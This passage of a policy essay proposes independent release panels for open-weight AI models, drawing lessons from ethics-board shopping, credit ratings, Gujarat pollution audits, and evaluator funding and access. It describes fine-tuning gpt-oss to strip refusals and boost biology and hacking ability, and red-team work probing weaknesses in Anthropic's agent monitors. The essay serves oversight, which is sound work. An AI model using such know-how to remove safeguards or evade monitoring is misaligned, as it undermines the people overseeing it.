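BioWorld identified the board that approved the plan as Coast IRB. According to Applied Clinical Trials, Coast's chief executive protested that the investigators had committed fraud, and had forged the licence after Coast asked for proof that the researcher was qualified. The complaint is partly reasonable, since none of the three boards spotted the forgery. But the other two also received false papers, and they objected to what the plan said. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast announced in April 2009 that it would close.

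Three boards are too few to estimate an error rate, and these were probably weaker than average because they were chosen for requiring little paperwork. But a sponsor looking for an easy approval would choose the same way.

The investigators also set up an ethics board that had a website and a mailbox but no medical expertise, and advertised "Fast Approval!". Five real companies enquired, and a sixth sent in paperwork to add one of its clinics to a trial involving invasive surgery. These companies probably had not looked closely at the board's qualifications.

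### The disclosure rule the FDA dropped

In 1998 the health department's inspector general reported hearing of "a few situations" in which sponsors unhappy with one board had moved to another without telling it about the first. The inspector general recommended requiring sponsors to disclose earlier reviews. In 2002 the FDA published an advance notice, which comes before a proposed rule, and asked for comments.

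The FDA received 55 comments on a possible rule about board shopping. Most commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of the practice and did not think it was a significant problem, according to the FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006). Many worried about the work of sharing information between boards, especially for studies at many sites. The FDA withdrew the idea in January 2006, concluding that board shopping either did not happen or did not matter enough to justify a rule.

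That conclusion was stronger than the evidence. The inspector general had complained that the second board never finds out about the first, so a board deceived in this way would also have reported no first-hand knowledge. Sponsors would have known, but had no reason to say so. None of this proves that shopping was common, and the Coast case three years later shows only that anyone looking for a lenient board could find one.

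The workload objection is weaker for model releases. There are perhaps 20 large models a year to track, compared with thousands of trials, and the rule on linked applications that Liang and colleagues proposed would require a developer to fill in a few lines on a form.

### How good are the reviews?

The FDA found its most serious class of violation in 7% of its inspections of commercial boards between 2010 and 2021, compared with 4% for all boards. But the most common faults were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. A board can keep good records and still approve dangerous studies, and the FDA does not choose boards for inspection at random.

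GAO found no validated measure of how well a board protects people. Harm in a trial depends on the sponsor, the researchers and luck as well as the board, so the board's effect is hard to isolate. Officials have since met with experts to discuss possible measures but have not adopted any, according to GAO's updates. An FDA assessment completed in 2024 found that commercial boards reviewed about half of the research the agency regulates but accounted for under 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. The FDA now plans to inspect commercial boards at least once every five years.

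The evidence does not show that commercial boards are worse than university boards, which have their own conflicts of interest. Universities earn money from the research their boards review. GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic boards in which a quarter of the members with conflicts of interest said they had voted on a study in which they had a conflict.

When nobody can measure the quality of a review, customers compare reviewers on what they can see, such as price, speed and the likelihood of approval. Release panels would have the same problem. GAO's sting suggests a partial solution: occasionally submitting a model with a dangerous ability deliberately built in, to see whether the reviewers find it.

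### Why borrowers pay for their own ratings

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and a credit rating grades how likely the borrower, or issuer, is to repay it. The top grade is AAA. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. The usual explanation is that cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying.

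Bond issuers want high ratings because a better grade lowers the interest they have to offer. Many pension funds are allowed to buy only bonds that an agency has rated "investment grade", so a small change near that line can matter a great deal.

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because the study compares ratings of the same bonds, borrowers becoming safer in general can't explain the change.

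Ratings rose by about 20% of a category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The higher ratings cut interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving issuers about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid S&P higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A conflict of interest would produce that pattern, whereas a general correction of overly harsh ratings would probably have raised the other bonds' ratings too.

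A higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues that a contract with the issuer should give the rating agency more confidential information. The same seems plausible for AI, since a developer may show more to a reviewer it hired than to one it sees as an opponent.

### Did competition make ratings worse?

Politicians and regulators long hoped that more competition would improve credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued under a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare industries while controlling for fixed differences between them and for trends over time.

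Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the test, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share.

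Moody's and S&P rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so issuers were not using Fitch to avoid the older agencies. Becker and Milbourn's main explanation is that an agency with few rivals protects its reputation for accuracy because its future profits depend on it, and competition reduces those profits. Defaults are also rare and can come years after a rating, so an agency that becomes lenient may not face consequences soon.

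Economists disagree about the result. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule out other explanations in several ways, such as predicting Fitch's later share from its 1995 share alone. *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch's Market Share on Credit Ratings* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries in another way and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Neither study found the improvement in ratings that supporters of competition had predicted from adding another agency paid by issuers.

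### Can reputation keep a paid reviewer honest?

Sam Bonsall, an accounting professor, told Penn State that his research with colleagues counters studies that accuse issuer-paid rating agencies of favouring their clients. He says the agencies act responsibly because they have a reputation to maintain.

How lenient a credit rating agency is seems to depend less on who pays it than on the agency's own habits. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which was paid by investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and had similar or lower accuracy.

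Investors also correct for lenient ratings. Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors demand higher interest when the issuer-paid rating is more favorable than the investor-paid one. This protects professional investors reasonably well. But most people whom a dangerous model might harm have no dealings with its developer, so they cannot charge it more when its approval is dubious.

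The strongest evidence against relying on reputation comes from the mortgage boom. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends having issuers pay for their own ratings, answers that even among mortgage securities, the lower-rated ones defaulted more often. But a correct ranking is not enough when people use the grades as thresholds. A reviewer could rank ten AI models correctly from safest to most dangerous and still approve three that are too dangerous to release.

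Corporate and mortgage ratings probably differed because the customers did. Thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, and an agency could lose almost any one of them without much harm. A few large banks packaged most of the mortgages, brought the agencies repeated deals, and could sound out several agencies before deciding which to hire. Frontier AI developers are more like those banks than like ordinary bond issuers.

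### Private ratings

The latest dispute concerns private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and similar lenders make directly to companies. A rating agency may rate such a loan in a private letter that only the parties see. American life insurers hold many of these loans, and regulators use the ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must keep against losses. The insurer therefore wants a high rating almost as much as the borrower does, so it doesn't act as a check on the agency the way a buyer usually would.

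The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates the state regulators, compared private ratings with its own staff's judgements for about a hundred investments. The private ratings averaged almost three steps higher on the rating scale. The association took the study off its website in 2025, so it is weaker evidence than it first seemed, and the gap alone doesn't show which side was right. In November 2025 Colm Kelleher, chairman of the Swiss bank UBS, said that insurers were shopping for ratings much as banks had before 2008. Agencies dispute such charges, and outsiders cannot easily settle this because they cannot read the private rating letters.

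A developer could use private reviews of its models in the same way, by commissioning several in confidence and publishing the most favourable without disclosing that the others exist.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each reviewer wrongly clears a harmful model 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* reviewers refuse is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one clears the model is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 41% for five reviewers.

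A developer with a safe model also benefits from trying a second reviewer. The table assumes that each reviewer wrongly refuses a safe model 20% of the time, that one model in 20 is harmful, and that the developer stops at the first approval.

| Reviewers the developer will try | Chance a harmful model gets cleared | Chance every reviewer refuses a safe model | Harmful share of cleared models |
|---|---|---|---|
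| 1 | 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19% | 4% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.03% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 65% | Almost zero | 3.3% |

An approval that took up to five tries leaves about three times as much risk as one from a single reviewer, but someone who sees only the final approval cannot tell which row applies.

The table also shows why seeking a second opinion is not always an abuse. If 19 of 20 models are safe, allowing a second try would, on average, let through about three useful models that had been wrongly refused and 0.09 harmful ones. That is worthwhile unless a harmful release does more than about 34 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. Most software would not do that much damage, but a model that could help someone start an epidemic easily could.

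Reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because they read the same research and use similar tests. Suppose half of each reviewer's 10% chance of error comes from a blind spot that all five share. A developer who tries all five then has a 27.5% chance of clearance instead of 41%. Shared blind spots make shopping for a reviewer less useful to the developer, but they also make an honest second opinion less likely to catch a mistake.

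Differences in strictness between reviewers help a developer that wants a harmful model cleared. Suppose one of the five reviewers clears 40% of harmful models and the other four clear 2.5% each, which keeps the average at 10%. A developer that tries all five has a 46% chance of getting a harmful model cleared. A developer that knows which reviewer is lenient can go there first and have a 40% chance on a single try. It would have no earlier refusal to report, so a rule like the one the FDA considered would not catch it. Going straight to the lenient reviewer is probably the more realistic danger in a small industry where everybody knows the reviewers.

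### Who pays to have AI models checked?

Most outside testing of AI models is voluntary, and the money comes from several places. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute. The nonprofit METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Commercial testing firms charge developers.

Funding from a developer can cause trouble even for a respected research group. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. It became widely known only afterward that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them. Epoch AI's contract had restricted what it could disclose, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch AI's staff conceded that they should have been more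 open. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems.

Illinois will require outside audits of large AI developers. Its AI Safety Measures Act, passed in 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, 2026). Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York ask large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

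The developer hires the auditor and pays the fee. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer. Wilson Sonsini writes that the auditor must also get the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted copies of documents the developer redacts before publishing.

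These rules prevent the crudest form of influence, a bonus for a clean report, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can presumably choose another the next year. Because so few developers are above the threshold, each contract would matter a great deal to an auditor. A firm that audited five of them for equal fees would lose a fifth of its income from those audits if one left, a much larger share than S&P would lose if one bond issuer did.

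An Illinois auditor may have less room for leniency than a release panel would. The auditor checks whether a developer did what its published safety framework promised, which is mostly a question of fact, so another auditor could verify the answer. A panel would have to judge questions such as whether a model gives too much help with virology, where a generous reviewer is much harder to catch. But the framework itself can be weak, as under California's SB 53, and the auditor cannot stop a release.

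No state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports, according to DLA Piper (2026). Developers must keep each report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. Investigators might therefore obtain the full report after an accident, which gives an auditor some reason to be careful. It is less clear when the five years begin for an open-weight model, since copies stay in use after the developer stops offering it.

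## Which ways of paying reviewers protect their judgement?

Illinois will bar developers from paying an auditor for a good result, but apparently not from choosing the auditor. An experiment in Gujarat, India, took both powers away from the polluting factories under review. It is the best evidence so far on whether changing how reviewers are paid makes them more honest.

### The Gujarat experiment

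In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the state regulator. On paper, auditors had good reason to be honest. They needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

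These rules did little good. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making them up.

The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories around the state's two largest cities. They chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

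1. Random assignment. The researchers drew an auditor for each factory, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A fixed fee from a central pool. The pool paid about $900 per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Other factories paid about $480 on average.
3. Repeat checks. Engineers from colleges that never audited these factories repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within two weeks.
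4. Bonus pay, in the second year only. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers visited a sample of factories in both groups so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' findings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit.

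The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired it. So the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system than at the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extreme readings account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap them.

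The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the worst polluters cleaned up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where factories had reason to fear penalties. If a release panel's rulings are purely advisory, honest evaluators might give it accurate reports without changing what developers release.

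### What a release panel could copy

Random assignment and a fixed fee would transfer easily from pollution audits to AI reviews. Repeat checks would work better for AI than for pollution, because a chimney's output varies from day to day while a file of weights stays the same. If a second team runs the same tests on the same file and gets a very different result, the difference comes from the testers or from chance.

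Bonus pay is harder to copy from Gujarat, where engineers could measure the pollution, because nobody can measure the true risk of a release in time to pay a bonus. Rewarding panelists whose rulings later looked right would also favour refusal, since a refusal can't be proved wrong if the model is never published. Evaluators could earn bonuses when others reproduce their test results, but panelists should get none for their votes.

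The trial tested the four parts only as a package because the sample was too small to test each separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe from the factory. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers.

Reported pollution jumped in the new system when the bonus began, but not in the other group, which is some weaker evidence that the bonus had an effect. A panel that copied only Gujarat's central payment pool could not expect the same results.

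Forty-two audit firms worked in the trial's first year, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model. If its evaluator were drawn at random from three, a developer would have a fair idea whom to expect. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. The economists suggest longer assignments in such cases. Two years with one developer, followed by a compulsory change, might be a reasonable compromise.

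The trial also lasted only two years, and its central pool used money raised for the research. It therefore shows what such a pool can do, but doesn't settle who should fund one every year.

### Who can cut the money, and when

In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* called for a task force to study how to fund outside audits of AI. Almost six years later, Brundage and colleagues still found little evidence about alternatives to having the company under review pay. AI assessors rely mainly on company payments and philanthropy, which a single company or donor can stop.

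| Source of money | Who can cut it | When |
|---|---|---|
| One-off endowment | Nobody, once the founders have paid | Never, though costs may outgrow it |
| Renewable grants from a developer | The developer | At each renewal, or before any instalment it still owes |
| Levy on developers | The legislature, or a court that strikes down the law | When the law changes; a payer can only delay |
| Fee for each review | Each developer | Whenever it submits fewer models |
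| Public money | The legislature, and sometimes officials who hold back spending | Every budget year |
| Philanthropy | The donor | At the end of each grant |

Renewable grants make a panel dependent on whoever renews them, a problem Meta's Oversight Board ran into in 2026 when its budget came up for negotiation. A panel funded by fees per review would not need renewals, but it would lose income whenever a refusal discouraged the next submission.

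Public money makes the panel financially independent of developers but exposes it to government pressure. Philanthropy avoids both problems, but people who care enough about AI risk to fund a review panel probably have strong views on it, and a panel that approved most releases might worry about its next grant. Donors whose wealth is in AI companies' shares could push the panel towards either approving or rejecting releases.

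An endowment protects reviewers' judgement best, as long as it is held in cash or a broad mix of investments. If a developer gave its own shares, the panel's wealth would rise and fall with the launches it was judging.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay reviewers. An insurer that covers a developer's liability wants an accurate review because it pays for the reviewer's mistakes. This would suit closed models better than open ones. If someone uses downloaded weights to commit a crime, the victim may never learn which model was used, and the insurer would have nothing to pay.

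### New York's levy

New York has already enacted a levy on large AI developers to fund an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The levy is part of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that it applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a very high computing threshold. Each pays a share of the office's running costs. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer that does not pay may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

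The levy does not depend on what the office finds, and closed and open developers both pay it. The section that creates it requires "pro rata shares" but does not specify whether they should be based on revenue, the number of models or something else. The total to be shared is also unclear. The office made its first full-time hire only in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

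The New York Department of Financial Services says it is funded entirely by charges to the firms it regulates. But it regulates more than 3,000 financial institutions, so it can displease any one of them without putting much of its budget at risk. The AI office will have only a few firms paying for it, each with lawyers and a reason to press for a smaller budget.

Developers may reasonably object to an open-ended bill. When New York's Department of Financial Services proposed charging cryptocurrency firms for its oversight costs, it gave no figures, according to Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense*. Trustees whom the developers do not appoint could set a release panel's budget and publish it three years ahead. That would limit the bill and prevent anyone from reducing it after an unwelcome ruling.

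The main threat to New York's levy is political. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT warns that the RAISE Act could be a prime target. If a court struck down the Act, the levy would end too, so the panel would need a reserve even if every developer paid on time.

### The board that never assigned a rating

The United States came close to using assigned reviewers for credit ratings. In 2010, Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker won Senate support for an independent board that would choose the agency to rate each structured product, such as a bundle of mortgages, instead of letting the issuer choose (Carrier Management, 2013).

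The final version of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law, changed the Senate's plan. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first, then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary and found no better alternative. CEPR's *NYT and WaPo Can't Find Out About Franken Amendment* blames the delay on Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee in charge of the bill.

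The study came out in December 2012, and SEC staff recommended more research, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). The SEC held a public discussion the following May, and the two senators then wrote again asking for rules. Six years after the act, the SEC had neither set up the system nor endorsed another, according to Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete*.

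The SEC's staff had two serious doubts. An issuer could still hire more agencies and publish their more favourable ratings alongside the assigned one, and some agencies might refuse to take part. The agencies said they could easily manage any conflict of interest.

A release review scheme can answer the first doubt by allowing publication only with the assigned panel's approval. A developer could still commission a flattering private review, but that review would not permit publication. The Gujarat trial suggests an answer to the second doubt, since more auditors volunteered in both years than the trial could use, probably because the fee was good.

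This history doesn't show that assignment would have failed. Assignment had no start date, and the SEC could keep studying it indefinitely. Founders of a release panel should write the assignment rule into the first contract and set a fixed date for the draw to begin.

Someone also has to run the draw and judge who is qualified for it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) suggests an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the body that supervises the auditors of American public companies. The board could discipline bad auditors, require all auditors to rotate, and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

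### One panel, one register

A developer that cannot choose its panel can still try to get a more favourable one. If reviewers ask difficult questions, it can withdraw the model, alter it slightly and submit it again. GAO's undercover investigators withdrew their submissions to two sceptical ethics boards, and nothing would have stopped a real sponsor from going to a third.

A register of submissions would close this route. Each entry would be created when a developer submits a model and would stay on the register whatever happened next. It would record the tests completed, the outcome and a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. Since a few minutes of fine-tuning would change the fingerprint, the developer would also have to name the model it started from. Closely related models would go back to the same panel.

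A fully public register would reveal products before their launch. Reviewers could see entries at once, and the public could see them when the model is released or after a year, whichever comes first.

The register would also settle an argument that stalled the rule for ethics boards, because it would share reviewers' findings and provide evidence of any shopping. In *Under scrutiny*, an article on that proposal, one opponent argued that no rule was needed without evidence of shopping. Helen Panageas, a hospital official, replied in effect that boards were "operating in a vacuum" without one another's findings.

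Developers should still have to disclose refusals by reviewers outside the register, such as a foreign institute or a private testing firm. The new panel should finish its own tests and take a provisional vote before reading about these refusals, because reviewers who know that others have refused may stop investigating for themselves.

Assigning one panel should not rule out appeals, because a panel will sometimes refuse a safe model. The rules for an appeal matter a good deal if, as before, we assume that a panel wrongly clears 10% of harmful models and wrongly refuses 20% of safe ones, and that its mistakes are independent of other panels' mistakes.

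| Rule after a refusal | Harmful models cleared | Safe models refused for good |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 10% | 20% |
| One new panel can approve | 19% | 4% |
| Two new panels must both approve | 10.9% | 7.2% |

Requiring two new panels to agree removes almost two-thirds of the wrongful refusals and adds very little risk. The three candidates for each specialist seat could fill the new panels, but the chair and lay members would need substitutes. Shared blind spots would make the real gains smaller.

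### A sample budget

The budget below is for the 21-person panel described earlier. It assumes that developers submit 20 models a year and that only the four riskiest need a full review. All prices are illustrative assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 21 people at $100,000 | 2.10 |
| Former members | Seven at half pay, during the two-year ban on industry jobs | 0.35 |
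| Evaluators and engineers | 12 people at $350,000, including overheads | 4.20 |
| Lawyers and administrators | Five people at $200,000 | 1.00 |
| Screening | 20 models at $50,000 | 1.00 |
| Full tests | Four models at $1 million | 4.00 |
| Repeat checks | A second team repeats a fifth of all tests | 1.00 |
| Secure premises and computers | Fixed sum | 1.50 |
| Insurance and legal costs | Fixed sum | 1.00 |
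| Reserve | Builds up half a year's costs in under five years | 1.85 |
| Total | | 18.00 |

The total cost depends most on how many models get a full review. Fully reviewing all 20 would raise it to about $37 million, even without more staff. Evaluators' pay is the other large uncertainty, because AI companies want to hire the same people. Doubling their pay would add $4.2 million.

An endowment that spent 4% of its value each year would need $450 million to cover $18 million a year. That is well above the $280 million or so that Meta has given its Oversight Board, and few founders would pay that much at once. A levy backed by a reserve is more realistic.

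Suppose five developers share the bill. In the last column, fees are based on revenue, but companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt, as in New York, and no company pays more than 40% of the total.

| Developer's annual revenue | Equal shares ($ million) | By revenue ($ million) | By revenue, with exemption and cap ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 3.60 | 14.38 | 7.20 |
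| $20 billion | 3.60 | 2.88 | 7.20 |
| $4 billion | 3.60 | 0.58 | 2.88 |
| $1 billion | 3.60 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| $200 million | 3.60 | 0.03 | 0 |

Splitting the budget equally would cost the smallest developer 1.8% of its revenue, which could lead it to stop releasing open-weight models. Charging $900,000 per submission would raise the same total and burden small developers almost as much. Shares based purely on revenue are fairer, but the largest company would supply 80% of the budget, and a dispute over one invoice could close the panel.

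The cap fixes that at some cost to mid-sized companies. The $4 billion developer pays ten times the share of its revenue that the $100 billion one does, though still less than 0.1%. If the largest company stopped paying, a full reserve would cover the gap for about 13 months, giving the panel time to go to court.

Developers of closed models should also pay the levy, even though the panel would not review their models. If only companies that publish weights paid, the levy would penalise openness, and a developer could avoid it by keeping its models closed. The panel would then lose income whenever its refusals led a developer to stop publishing weights.

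## What must a panel be able to see and test?

The developer decides what an evaluator can examine, no matter how the evaluator is chosen and paid. In Gujarat, the engineers who checked pollution auditors' work could take their own readings at the chimney. An evaluator who receives only the developer's written report cannot take independent measurements.

### From a summary to the full weights

A developer can give a panel anything from a summary to the model itself. Each level of access in the table usually includes the levels above it.

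| Access | Question it can answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary | Does the developer's conclusion follow from the tests it reports? | Whether it reported all of them |
| Internal documents and answers to questions | Did the summary leave out bad results or internal disagreement? | Whether the results are right |
| Queries to the finished model | What would an ordinary user get? | What the model could do if it stopped refusing |
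| Queries to a version without safeguards | What do the refusals hide? | What further training could add |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | How much could someone add with modest effort? | Anything the service blocks |
| Full weights on secure machines | How much work does it take to undo the safeguards, and is this the file the developer will publish? | What people will work out after release |

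By reading documents and asking questions, a panel can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, but it won't catch a test that someone ran badly and reported in good faith. The evaluators had this kind of access for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report. They read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and they got answers to more than two dozen questions.

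Most outside testing so far has used queries to a model on the developer's servers, and testers who make too few queries can miss rare but dangerous behavior. If a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. OpenAI notes in its guidance on outside evaluations that a model's performance now depends on the setup around it as well as on the model itself. A tester who can't give the model a web browser or let it run code will underestimate what it can do.

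A release panel should insist on access to the full weights. If it can only query the model, anyone with enough hardware will be able to test the model more thoroughly the day after publication than the panel could before it. The developer plans to publish the weights, so it can hardly argue that they are too secret for nine panelists and their staff. It can reasonably worry about a leak before the ruling, and about its training data and code, which would stay private after the release.

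### The model that other people will make

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why tests of the model as shipped are not enough. Developers of closed models rely heavily on filters that run alongside the model, but anyone who holds the weights can leave the filters out. With enough fine-tuning, users can also undo even safeguards built to resist tampering, though these are more expensive to remove. So the panel has to ask how much money, time and skill an attacker would need to remove the safeguards, and what the model could do afterwards.

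The version of a model meant for release can score far lower on tests of dangerous capabilities than a modified copy. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the release version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do as well as it could in biology scored higher than human experts. It still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which is closer to what a novice would need.

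A panel needs to be able to test safeguards, because a description doesn't show how well they work. Casper and colleagues report that some research groups have greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering its training data. OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

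The panel also needs a safety margin, because attackers keep improving their methods after a release. Wallace and colleagues say that larger training sets and better tools might have made their altered model more capable. Attackers can also make many attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the copy they had trained for hacking would solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles if given 367 tries at each. That many tries is impractical against a live system but feasible for someone searching public code for flaws.

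Suppose the panel's danger line on some test is 50 points and the altered model scores 42. If the panel expects a year of better tools and training to add 10 points, the model will probably reach 52, so the panel should treat it as over the line. The panel could base its estimate on measured gains by using the newest methods to retest the models it approved a year earlier.

A panel should be able to fine-tune rival models as well as the one under review. To estimate marginal risk, OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with other companies' open models that it had not fine-tuned. That understated what the rivals could do, so gpt-oss looked riskier than it probably was. This error was on the cautious side, but a panel shouldn't count on that in other reviews. A panel could keep a library of fine-tuned rival models and reuse it in every review, while a single developer would find it hard to justify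 maintaining one.

Few developers test in this way. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review published by RAND, sets out four criteria for evaluations that address the particular risks of open weights, which tests designed for closed models miss. Of the 37 families of open-weight models it reviewed, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four criteria and most met none. Some developers may have done more than they published, but a panel should expect to run most of these tests itself.

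### How outsiders reviewed gpt-oss

OpenAI thought that fine-tuning might raise gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, to the "High" level of its safety framework in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help novices make a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company built an altered version for each of these two fields and asked outsiders to check its method.

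The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI hacking. OpenAI sent them an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, along with unpublished details of the training data, method and test setups, including earlier results from a closed model it had altered in the same way. The reviewers then had one hour to question Wallace and colleagues.

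SecureBio also ran four sets of biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and three to five points higher than the open Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. Two newer Chinese models were not included in the tests because they came out after SecureBio had finished.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on nine of those 12 and two of the other 10. It trained the altered biology model further in the laboratory skill where it was weak, and added a test of that skill with questions the model could not have seen. It replaced an outdated virology test with the current version and tried stronger setups around the model. It also made the paper clearer, for example about how much money and skill an attacker was assumed to have.

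OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field, and the company published the weights.

The review clearly improved the tests. A busy team can easily overlook an outdated virology test. But the outside reviewers mostly judged a written description of the method, and OpenAI chose which advice to take and decided what the results meant. A panel would decide for itself which of the 22 points had to be settled before release, and it would want more than an hour for its review.

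Wallace and colleagues also ran their tests on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, whose abilities were similar to those of the model OpenAI released. That saved time and probably did no harm here, but a panel should repeat its most important tests on the final file and check the file's fingerprint against the register.

### Desks and badges

Outside evaluators have since gained more access to the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data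 directly, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

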